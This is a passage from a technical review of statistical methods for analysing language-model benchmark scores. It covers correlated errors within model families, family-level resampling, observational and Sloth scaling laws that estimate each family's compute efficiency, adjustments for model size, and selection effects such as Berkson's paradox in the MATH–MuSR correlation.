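The standard errors in this regression are probably too small because it treats the 60,726 pairs from the Open LLM Leaderboard as independent observations, although each model appears in 348 of them. The architecture effect is so large relative to its standard error that it would very likely remain significant after a correction, but the company effect on HELM is less secure.

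On HELM, agreement was also 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, more than twice the effect of a shared company. Kim and colleagues conclude that models from different developers may be making more similar errors as they improve. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A question that misleads all models equally lowers the benchmark's mean but creates no correlation between benchmarks, so the extra agreement among related models matters more for counting independent rows.

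Two smaller studies found little such extra agreement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.44 in the two same-family pairs and at 0.39 on average across families, and each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, and that errors were not distinguishably more alike within families. Kohli's two same-family pairs are very little evidence, and neither result implies that hundreds of fine-tunes of one base model are independent.

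Kohli also used the design effect to calculate that the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. That figure applies to votes on a question, not to rows in a score matrix, where what all models have in common drops out.

Grouping models by company can also separate closely related ones. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An analyst who finds such a pair should keep only one model.

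### Resampling and leaving out families

An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing models at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result thousands of times. When models are related, the bootstrap should draw whole families instead. For 40 base models, each round draws 40 families with replacement, includes every member of a family each time that family is drawn, and recalculates the correlation or the factor loadings. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the confidence interval. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, found that drawing whole pairings of models and then conversations made the intervals about 1.5 times wider than drawing conversations alone.

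That comparison had only five pairings, too few to make even the wider intervals reliable. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5 per cent false positive rate have an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent. Forty base models are slightly below the minimum, and a dozen developers are far below it.

With so few groups, leaving out one family at a time is more informative. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) used both methods. It resampled its 16 families of data sets, but for its six families of algorithms it refitted its regression six times, leaving out one family each time. In the invented table of nine models, the within-family correlation of 0.17 between mathematics and coding rises to 0.5 without developer B and falls to zero without A or without C, so no conclusion should rest on it.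 Leaving out OpenAI would be an obvious test of the reasoning factor that Burnell and colleagues found, since two InstructGPT models contributed most of its variation.

The same method can test prediction. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimates full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions, and in one experiment it kept all of one family's models out of the training data. The held-out families ranged in size from 19 models to 59 (Qwen). Holding out a family tests how well a relation found in other families carries over to an unseen developer. A random split of the models cannot test this if models from the same family end up on both sides.

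Researchers can also limit how many models each source contributes. Kim and colleagues kept at most five models from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) kept at most three from any one paper, which removed about 50 models. An alternative analysis in that paper kept those models and accounted for their dependence, with consistent results. Hardy and colleagues also kept all the submissions but gave each contributor its own random effect, a shared shift in the scores of that contributor's models. In their analysis, contributors account for about 9 per cent of the score variance and architectures for about 4 per cent.

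Keeping only one model per family is the strictest limit and a useful check on a pooled correlation. Many random draws are preferable to always taking the best model, which selects on the scores. The average over the draws estimates what the pooled correlation would be if every family counted equally. It does not estimate the between-family correlation, because each chosen model still differs from its family's mean. Using fewer models also makes the estimate less precise. With 40 families, a correlation of 0.6 from a single draw has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.77.

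## Estimating how efficiently each family turns compute into capability

A family's mean score depends partly on how much compute its developer used, so a high mean does not show that the training recipe is good. Measuring compute efficiency requires comparing families at equal compute. Two families rarely contain models trained with exactly the same amount of compute, so the comparison needs an estimate of how capability rises with compute in each family. Two 2024 papers proposed ways to make this estimate from published benchmark scores, without training new models.

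### The observational scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it, usually compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and approximated as C = 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. Researchers traditionally fit a separate line for each model family and each benchmark, which is difficult because most families have only three to five sizes.

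Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a small set of shared capabilities between compute and scores. Their law has three parts:

benchmark scores ≈ Γ S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

score on a new task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S is a short list of numbers describing one model's capabilities, and Γ holds the weights that turn those capabilities into benchmark scores. Γ has no subscript f, so the weights are the same for every family. In the second line, each family f has its own slope θ_f, the capability gained per unit of log compute, and its own intercept ν_f. The third line predicts performance on a task outside the original benchmarks. The S-shaped function σ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

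Fitting a separate line for each of 21 families on each of eight benchmarks would require 336 slopes and intercepts. With three shared capabilities, the law needs 126, plus 24 benchmark weights.

Ruan and colleagues fill in the few missing scores, subtract each benchmark's mean and take the first three principal components as S. They can then regress each component on log C within each family to get the slope θ_f and intercept ν_f. S requires only benchmark scores, so they can calculate it even for closed models whose compute is secret, but the slope and intercept of a closed family remain unknown.

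### Evidence from 77 base models

The main data set contained 77 open base models in 21 families, each family being one series in different sizes, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), common sense, school mathematics, coding (HumanEval), truthfulness and working out what pronouns refer to in several languages. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 per cent. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, especially in mathematics and coding, and the third as programming.

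They did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance before extracting the components, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores had more weight, and the 80 per cent is not directly comparable with the shares in earlier sections. The models' training compute also varied by a factor of almost 50,000. The next section addresses the objection that the first component is mostly a proxy for size.

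Within families that had a consistent recipe and known compute, the first component rose roughly linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The second and third components were generally linear in log compute too, but the fit was weaker.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the families are tiny. Seven of the 21 have only one or two models, and another four have three. A line fits any two points exactly, so two-model families provide no test of it. If scores are normally distributed and there is no real relation, R² exceeds 0.9 about one time in five with three points. The chance falls to 5 per cent with four points and 1.4 per cent with five.

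Larger models in a series tend to score higher, but it is harder to tell whether scores rise linearly with log compute. If three models are evenly spaced in log compute and their scores rise at each step, R² is at least 0.75. It exceeds 0.9 whenever the middle model's score lies between 21 and 79 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest, so many curved relations would also give a high R². Pythia and OPT, two older series with eight models each, allow a much better test of linearity than Llama-2, which has three.

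Scores on single benchmarks also behave less regularly than the component. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, compute rises more than 160-fold and the score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, rises from 27 to 70 per cent. The MMLU score rises only from 25.3 to 25.6 per cent, because the models are guessing among four options. In the Qwen1.5 family, the MMLU score rises from 39 to 77 per cent. In principal components of raw scores, this contrast counts as a real difference in slope between the families, although much of it arises because MMLU is too hard to show progress among the Pythia models.

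If the law held exactly, every benchmark in a size series would be a straight-line function of log compute, and every within-family correlation would be +1 or −1. Even with an imperfect fit, two benchmarks that both rise with log compute at an R² of 0.9 must correlate at 0.8 or more. High correlations within a size series are therefore nearly automatic, and they are weak evidence that two skills are linked for any reason other than scale.

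### Efficiency or specialisation

Ruan and colleagues describe families as differing only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities. Their equation allows more than that. Pure efficiency would mean that family f gets from compute C exactly what a reference family gets from k_f × C, where k_f is a single number. Substituting this into the reference family's line gives

S = θ log(k_f C) + ν = θ log C + (ν + θ log k_f)

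So all families must share one slope θ, and their intercepts can differ only by a multiple of θ. But in the actual law, θ_f and ν_f are vectors with three free entries each, so they need not follow this pattern.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to general capability and 0.5 to coding. A family with offsets of +0.6 and +0.3 then performs as if it had 10^0.6, or about four times, the compute. A family with offsets of +0.6 and −0.3 is specialised. It looks about four times as efficient on general capability and a quarter as efficient on coding, so no single change in compute would match both offsets.

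Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama-2 7B further, largely on code, which raised its total compute by about a quarter. The published HumanEval score rose from 13 to 34 per cent, but MMLU fell from 44 to 31 and HellaSwag from 78 to 61. A change in efficiency along one direction could not raise one score while lowering the other two. Among larger models, CodeLlama 70B and Qwen1.5 72B used almost the same compute, but CodeLlama scored 10 points higher on HumanEval and 18 points lower on MMLU.

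Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, show the same thing in a family that looked exceptionally efficient. Phi-2 used about 1/37 as much compute as Llama-2 70B but scored higher on HumanEval, with 49 per cent against 30 per cent. But on the multilingual pronoun test, where guessing gives 50 per cent, Phi-2 scored 53 per cent and Llama-2 70B scored 82 per cent.

Ruan and colleagues identified Phi as an outlier and suggested that it appears efficient partly because the formula for C leaves out the compute that other models used to generate its training text. The intercept ν_f absorbs anything that is constant within a family and missing from C. That includes better data and methods, but also uncounted compute and benchmark questions that leaked into the training text. Ruan and colleagues note that their assumptions ignore leakage and differences in efficiency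 between members of one family.

The overall amount of specialisation is harder to estimate. The second and third components together account for about 17 per cent of the variance, so most variation lies along one direction. But that direction combines differences in compute and efficiency, and the variance shares alone cannot separate the two.

### Converting an offset into compute

An offset of 0.5 on a component means little by itself. If two families share a slope, dividing the offset by the slope gives the equivalent difference in log compute:

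compute multiple = 10^(offset / slope)

With a common slope of 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute, an offset of 0.5 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Because the offset is in the exponent, a modest error in it produces a large error in the multiple. If the true offset could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the multiple could range from 2.0 to 5.0.

The conversion does not work when the families' slopes differ. In the invented example below, family A gains 1.0 in capability for every tenfold increase in compute, and family B gains 0.5.

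| Training compute | A's capability | B's capability | Compute A needs to match B | Compute B needs to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | One-tenth as much |
| 10²³ | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | The same |
| 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 times as much | 10 times as much |

Family B is more efficient than family A at 10²² but less efficient at 10²⁴. Even at a fixed compute level, the size of the advantage depends on which family's slope is used to measure it. At 10²², B's lead equals a 3.2-fold difference in compute using A's slope and a 10-fold difference using B's. Any estimate of how many times more efficient one recipe is than another therefore needs a stated compute level and reference family.

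Ruan and colleagues deal with this by choosing one reference, Llama-2, and asking how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match each other model. They first combine the three capabilities into a single predicted performance P on a chosen task, then solve the Llama-2 line for compute:

log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

where w and b are the slope and intercept of P against log compute among the Llama-2 models. This puts all models on one scale for that task. The equivalent compute changes with the task, however, because each task weights the three capabilities differently.

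A rough calculation from their published scores shows how much it can change. Llama-2 70B used ten times the compute of Llama-2 7B and scored 26.0 points higher on MMLU and 17.1 points higher on HumanEval. Using those gains per tenfold increase in compute as the reference slopes gives the multiples below for three models of similar size.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | MMLU | HumanEval | Multiple from MMLU | Multiple from HumanEval |
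|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 108 | 64.1 | 15.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 62.0 | 34.8 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 106 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 0.26 | 13 |

The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the coding figures for Qwen and CodeLlama extend the Llama-2 line slightly beyond its largest model, and a line through two points gives no estimate of its error. The ranking is more informative. Yi is the most efficient of the three by MMLU and the least efficient by HumanEval, while CodeLlama is the reverse. A single number for each family would hide this difference, and an average of the two would depend on which benchmarks the analyst included.

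### Sloth

Estimating a slope for every family requires several models in every family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, avoided this by assuming that all families share the same slopes and differ only in their intercepts. The name is a pronunciation of SSLaws, for "skills scaling laws". For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, the level of skill k is

skill_k = a_fk + b_k1 log s + b_k2 log t + b_k3 (log s × log t)

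The b terms are the same in every family, and a_fk is family f's efficiency on skill k. The form comes from economics, where similar equations describe how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into output. A second equation turns skills into the expected score on benchmark j:

score_j = g_j + (1 − g_j) × σ_j(c_j + Σ_k Λ_jk × skill_k)

Here g_j is the score from guessing (25 per cent for four options), c_j is a constant for the benchmark, and Λ_jk is the loading of benchmark j on skill k. The curve σ_j is either a fixed S-shape or learned by a small neural network, constrained so that higher skill never lowers the score. The guessing term addresses the problem with Pythia on MMLU by allowing a weak model's skill to improve without a visible rise in score.

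Once the shared terms are known from other families, one model is enough to estimate a new family's efficiency. For example, if the model's size and training tokens contribute 1.4 to a skill but its benchmark scores imply a level of 1.9, the family's efficiency on that skill is 0.5. If the size and tokens of a larger model in the family would contribute 2.3, its predicted skill is 2.8. Sharing terms across families also reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, while a law with a separate intercept for every family on every benchmark has 396.

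Because a_fk has a separate value for each skill, Sloth allows specialisation, and an offset still converts into a different compute multiple for each skill. Sloth does not allow a family's advantage to grow or shrink with scale for reasons specific to that family. Some apparent differences in slope may come from the amount of training text rather than from the family itself, and the product term b_k3 captures this effect. Maia Polo and colleagues note that scores on two hard benchmarks hardly rise with size in EleutherAI's Pythia models, which had relatively little training text, but rise steeply in Qwen2, which had far more.

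In the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model in each test family and predicted the benchmark scores of the larger ones. They treated base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families, but when testing one they removed the other from the training data so that its scores could not inform the predictions. They also did not test an older generation if a newer one was in the training data. The table gives the average error for the Yi-1.5 family on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ranges cover versions with one to four skills or components.

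| Method | Offset for each family? | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | No | 11.0 |
| Total compute | Yes | 2.3 |
| Principal components predicted from compute | Yes | 3.5–5.3 |
| Size and tokens, each benchmark separately | Yes | 1.8 |
| Sloth | No | 5.6–6.6 |
| Sloth | Yes | 1.7–2.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the family its own offset. Knowing how one small Yi-1.5 model performed cut the error of the simple compute law by almost four-fifths. The shared skills added little accuracy over the method that used size and tokens for each benchmark separately. Maia Polo and colleagues report that Sloth's errors across all test families were similar to that method's or lower. The skills' main advantage is that they do as well with fewer parameters.

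Yi-1.5 is a favourable example with only three base models, and Sloth's errors reached about 10 points for at least one other family. On some benchmarks, Sloth predicted nearly as well without any family terms, so an offset was not always necessary.

A second test gave the methods the two smallest models of each family, so that the baselines could also fit a slope for each family. For Yi-1.5, the error of the simple compute law rose from 2.3 to 6.5 points, and the error of the principal-component method rose to between 8.8 and 10.9. Part of the increase may come from a harder target, because only the largest model was left to predict. But the two-skill version of Sloth had the same target, and its error stayed at about 2 points. Two small models evidently gave a poor estimate of the family's slope. Sharing slopes can therefore improve predictions even if families' true slopes differ somewhat.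 Random family effects, which pull each family's estimate towards the average of all families, are a compromise between shared and separate values.

Sloth also casts doubt on compute as a single measure. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted a model with three skills, which they named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and the amount of training text. Under the fitted equations, a budget of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs gives the best reasoning with 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens, but the best knowledge with 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both allocations are at limits the researchers set on the number of tokens, so the exact figures are unreliable. If the direction of the difference is right, two developers with identical recipes and equal compute could still produce different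 score profiles by dividing that compute differently, and an analyst who controlled only for C would mistake this for specialisation.

### Tests on newer models

Both laws describe models that are now old. Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in May 2024, before many of the test models existed, and checked them that September on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were generally reasonable and were more accurate than those based on compute. But they used the new models' benchmark scores as inputs, so the check only tested the step from capabilities to new tasks. It did not test the step from compute to capabilities, which is the one that family efficiency affects.

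*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) did address that step. Its results support skill-specific scaling patterns that vary across benchmarks and families, rather than a single aggregate law. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the upper boundary of capability at each level of compute on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The boundary rose clearly with compute for the first component but was almost flat for the second and third.

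Flat boundaries are consistent with the weaker linear trends that Ruan and colleagues found for those components within families, because a component can rise with compute in some families and fall in others. The flat boundaries suggest that more compute mostly improves general capability, and that positions on the other components depend more on what developers choose to train for.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) also extracts shared components, using 29 benchmark measurements. It first applies a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and again finds a broadly positive first component. It also gives closely related benchmarks less weight, so that a test with several variants does not count several times.

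Missing scores increasingly make the observational law hard to apply. The matrices that Ruan and colleagues released lack under 5 per cent of their entries, whereas the one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lacks 76.7 per cent. To apply the law to that matrix, one must either keep only the eight most complete benchmarks or fill in the gaps first. The paper still describes the law as the better tool for predicting the performance of a model stronger than any in the data, while its own method is designed to fill gaps among comparable models.

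### Post-training and test-time compute

The compute formula, C, covers little beyond pretraining. Ruan and colleagues left out instruction tuning because it usually involved a small fraction of the training data. But tuning can have a large effect even when it uses little compute. In Maia Polo and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions, tuning raised the instruction-following skill in every family shown, and affected it much more than differences in size and training text did. Its effects on reasoning and knowledge were mixed, and some models lost reasoning ability. Pooling base and tuned models when estimating efficiency would attribute gains from tuning to the pretraining recipe.

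The omission matters more for reasoning models, whose developers may spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining. If that training raises a capability by 0.5 and the slope is 1.0, leaving its compute out of C makes the family look 3.2 times as efficient as it is. Adding its FLOPs to C would correct the total, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may not have the same effect as a FLOP of pretraining, so a single slope may no longer fit.

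Compute spent while answering can also distort the comparison. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts give it a 65 per cent chance. If there is a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, it will then outperform a model that has a 40 per cent chance but makes only one attempt. An apparent difference in training efficiency between two families may therefore reflect only how many attempts or how much reasoning an evaluator allowed each family.

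Maia Polo and colleagues tried to predict the gains from repeated attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used seven models to fit an equation for each problem that estimates the chance of success from a model's skills, then predicted the results of three larger models. They report that the predictions followed the actual curves well, but seven models are very few for fitting a separate equation to every problem, and the three larger models came from the same families as the seven.

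Families can also differ in how much they gain from step-by-step reasoning. When Ruan and colleagues compared it with direct answers on school mathematics, most families benefited similarly, but Phi and DeepSeek-Coder began to benefit at lower levels of compute and then improved more slowly. Allowing more reasoning thus changes the slope of the relationship between compute and capability as well as its intercept, so a compute multiple measured between two families with short answers may not hold with long ones. Comparisons of training efficiency are safer between base models tested under the same fixed conditions, although we can learn little from them about the reasoning models that people use.

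## Removing model size and release date

Larger models and newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, and that alone can make benchmark scores correlate. Subtracting each family's mean score removes the effect of size completely if a family is a set of fine-tunes of one base model. If a family is a series of models of different sizes, differences in size remain, and if it is a developer's successive releases, differences in both size and release date remain.

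Adjusting for size or release date does not remove differences between model families. Yi-6B scored 20 points higher on MMLU than the slightly larger Llama-2 7B, a gap that no adjustment for parameter count would close. To find out whether two skills are correlated for reasons other than scale or general progress, an analyst has to account for size, date and family together.

### Residuals, partial correlations and size bands

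The usual method is to predict each benchmark score from the logarithm of parameter count and keep the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. A model with a positive residual does better than its size would suggest. The correlation between two benchmarks' residuals is their partial correlation. If the predictions are straight lines, it follows from three ordinary correlations, where x and y are the benchmarks and s is log size:

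partial r = (r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.7 with log size. Size then accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance in each score, leaving 0.51. It also accounts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the correlation between them, leaving 0.8 − 0.49 = 0.31. The partial correlation is 0.31 / 0.51 = 0.61. If size were the only link between the scores, their ordinary correlation would be 0.49 and their partial correlation would be zero. The result is sensitive to how well size predicts the scores. If each score correlated with log size at 0.9 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be −0.05.

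Researchers can also adjust for performance instead of size. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes language models on one dataset and correlates their performance on pairs of other datasets, after regressing out performance on the original one. Without that step, the correlations would mostly reflect that some models do better on every dataset. Adjusting for performance removes more than adjusting for size does, because it also removes differences in general capability that are unrelated to size.

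A simpler alternative is to calculate the correlation separately within bands of similarly sized models. This requires no assumption about how scores rise with size, but each band contains fewer models, and size still varies within it. Either method requires parameter counts, which developers of closed models seldom publish. Krakauer's table of 39 models has them for only 13. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the analyst must also choose whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones.

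A less obvious problem arises when families differ in both size and quality. In the invented example below, a tenfold increase in size adds 20 points in each of two families. The newer family needs only a tenth of the parameters to match the older one's scores.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Score predicted from size | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older family, small | 10 billion | 40 | 50 | −10 |
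| Older family, large | 100 billion | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Newer family, small | 1 billion | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Newer family, large | 10 billion | 60 | 50 | +10 |

A single line through all four models rises by only 10 points per tenfold increase in size, half the true effect. The larger model in each family therefore still has a residual 10 points above the smaller one's. If a second benchmark followed the same pattern, the two benchmarks' residuals would correlate perfectly within each family, only because of size, which the regression was meant to remove. Giving each family its own intercept solves this, because the slope then comes only from comparisons between models in the same family.

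Some studies check size and family in separate steps. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tests whether scores on translated benchmarks track scores on benchmarks written in the target language. It first calculates partial correlations that control for log total parameters and for Belebele, a multilingual reading test, and the strongest relationships remain. It then repeats its main analysis 17 times, leaving out one model family each time. The results for one Danish and one Estonian benchmark are positive with all families included, but the repeated analyses show that they depend on which models are in the sample.

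### Size and the general factor on BIG-Bench Hard

Kearns made the size adjustment on a much larger set of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of varied reasoning problems on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained 52 per cent of the variance in scores on Ruin names, a test of wordplay, but only 12 per cent on Web of lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

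After the adjustment, the mean rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about three-quarters of its original value, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. By the partial correlation formula, this drop would occur if size explained about 31 per cent of the variance of a typical subtask. The first eigenvalue, which measures the variance along the first component, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

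Kearns then built size into the factor analysis itself. In the ordinary factor model, x = Lf + e, nothing predicts a model's capabilities f. The structured capabilities model adds a second equation:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters and w holds one coefficient for each capability. The term ε lets two models of the same size have different capabilities. Kearns used five capabilities, the number that parallel analysis suggested for the raw scores.

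The model also transforms each score into log[(score − g) / (1 − score)], where g is the score expected from guessing. On a subtask with two options, 75 per cent correct becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.39. Raw scores flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100 per cent, so it is more realistic to assume that the transformed scores change linearly with log size.

Both versions in the table use the transformed scores. Higher is better for the comparative fit index (CFI), and lower is better for everything else.

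| Measure | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 |

AIC and BIC measure how probable a statistical model makes the observed scores, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Both improve by about 3,300 points when size is included. They treat the 4,395 language models as independent, which exaggerates the difference, but correcting for this probably wouldn't reverse the result. If there were effectively only 64 independent language models, the number of architectures on the leaderboard, the improvement in fit would shrink to about 48 points, still more than the penalty of 10 to 21 points for five extra coefficients.

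The other three measures, which compare the correlations a model implies with the observed ones, get slightly worse when size is included. This is probably because the structured model lets size affect a subtask only through the five capabilities, so it cannot reproduce any additional effect of size on a particular subtask. All three measures remain within or close to the range that Kearns considers excellent.

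Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for model size, and calls it illusory. The main evidence is a comparison of two factor models. An ordinary model of the untransformed scores has one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, while the three largest factors in the structured model, which transforms the scores and includes size, have 41, 36 and 14 per cent. But the transformed model without size divides the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor and adding size changed little. Kearns's factors can also correlate with each other, so splitting the variance among them does not rule out a general factor above them. Size explains only 47 per cent of the dominant factor, so that factor is not merely a measure of size.

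Held-out predictions support the same conclusion. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the omitted subtask using the lowest 80 per cent of its scores, and then predicted the top 20 per cent. The mean squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components of the kind used in observational scaling laws, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model had lower error than the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from one subtask, Temporal sequences. The much larger gap between either method and size alone is more informative. Scores on other subtasks greatly improve the predictions, which would be surprising if subtask scores had little in common except size.

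The residuals still contain family offsets, because parameter count omits the amount and quality of training text and everything else that makes one recipe more efficient than another. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is therefore not yet a within-family correlation. Kearns also fitted a single curve per subtask across all families, so some of the effect of size may remain too, as in the invented example.

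Under the decomposition formula, an overall residual correlation of 0.48 is consistent with different within-family correlations. If half of the residual variance lies between base models, and their mean residuals correlate at 0.8, the within-family correlation is only 0.16, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.48. If the residuals correlate equally at both levels, the within-family correlation is 0.48. Grouping the 4,395 models by base model and subtracting each group's mean would distinguish these cases and also remove the effect of size.

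### MATH and MuSR

Adjusting for size made Kearns's correlations smaller. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) claims that size can also hide a negative correlation between two skills. It compared MATH with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as long stories. The rank correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a curated subset of 188. *BenchScope* describes this reversal as a Simpson's paradox driven by model size.

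The sign of the correlation matters when averaging the two scores. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at r, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r) / 2). That limit is 0.87 when r is +0.5 but only 0.42 when r is −0.64, so an overall ranking of the subset would be a poor guide to either skill.

If size explained the reversal, the correlation in the full leaderboard should turn negative among models of similar size. The published figures do not show this:

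| Models | Number | Control for size | Correlation between MATH and MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | None | About +0.50 |
| Full leaderboard, size known | 3,502 | Partial correlation | +0.32 |
| Curated subset | 188 | None | −0.64 |
| Curated subset | 188 | Partial correlation | −0.63 |
| Curated subset, 14–35 billion parameters | 111 | Size band | −0.68 |
| Curated subset, over 35 billion | 50 | Size band | −0.30 |

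The correlation is positive in the full leaderboard and negative in the subset, both before and after controlling for size. The control narrows the gap between the two correlations by only about a sixth, from 1.14 to 0.95. Sha and Zhao concede that something besides scale must affect the correlation in the subset, but they still attribute the difference mostly to the subset's different mix of sizes, which is hard to reconcile with their own partial correlations.

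They also report that MATH and MuSR correlate positively in all seven parts of the leaderboard they examined, including the Qwen models, the Llama models and several size ranges. This is the closest their results come to a within-family test, but it is a rough one because the Qwen and Llama groups each cover many base models of different sizes and generations. Some correlations remain strong within these parts, such as the one between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which is 0.97 among the Qwen models and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters.

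The choice of the 188 models is therefore a more likely cause. Sha and Zhao say these are all the models with public subtask scores, and that well-known models are over-represented. Public availability cannot be the only criterion, at least for BBH, because Kearns obtained BBH subtask scores for 4,395 models from the same leaderboard. At least 161 of the 188 have more than about 14 billion parameters. Sha and Zhao do not list the subset by family, and the preprint's references include placeholder identifiers, so its figures need an independent check.

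Selecting models for their performance can by itself create a negative correlation, as grouping them by total score does, because a model with a low MATH score usually has to be good at something else to become well known. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a causal reasoning benchmark, treats it separately from Simpson's paradox, since the misleading association comes from how the models were selected rather than from a third variable that influences both scores.

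A rough calculation shows that the effect can be large. If two normally distributed scores correlate at +0.5, keeping only the 4 per cent of models with the highest total leaves a correlation of about −0.44. If the starting correlation is the size-adjusted +0.32, the result is −0.59, close to what Sha and Zhao found. This assumes that the 188 models kept, out of 4,576, were the ones with the highest totals. The other benchmarks suggest that selection on performance was milder. Equally strict selection on the total of BBH and MMLU-Pro would have reduced their correlation from 0.96 to about 0.73, but it is still 0.96 in the subset.

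The mix of families could produce the rest. Suppose the correlation within families is +0.32, and some families in the subset are strong on MATH and weak on MuSR while others are the reverse. Even if the family means had a correlation of −1, about 73 per cent of the variance would have to lie between families for the overall correlation to be −0.64. That is a large share, but it is possible in a small sample dominated by a few base models. Selection and family mixing together require less extreme assumptions than either alone.

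In the subset, MATH and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, both correlate negatively with MuSR and with the science benchmark GPQA, while MuSR and GPQA correlate positively with each other, at 0.69. A mixture of base and instruction-tuned models might cause this split, because MATH and IFEval require written answers whereas MuSR and GPQA are multiple-choice. If so, MATH and IFEval should correlate strongly with each other, but Sha and Zhao classify only two pairs as strongly positive, and this is not one of them.

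Someone choosing a model with 14 to 35 billion parameters should therefore not assume that a higher mathematics score comes with a lower MuSR score, although Sha and Zhao advise readers to expect this. Their advice would be sound for the 111 models of that size in their subset. Drawing random samples of 111 models of that size from the full leaderboard would show whether it applies more widely.

### Release date

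Few closed models have published parameter counts, so size is of little use for comparing them, but their release dates are public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, compared 15 benchmarks. Each pair had at least five models in common, and the median rank correlation across pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

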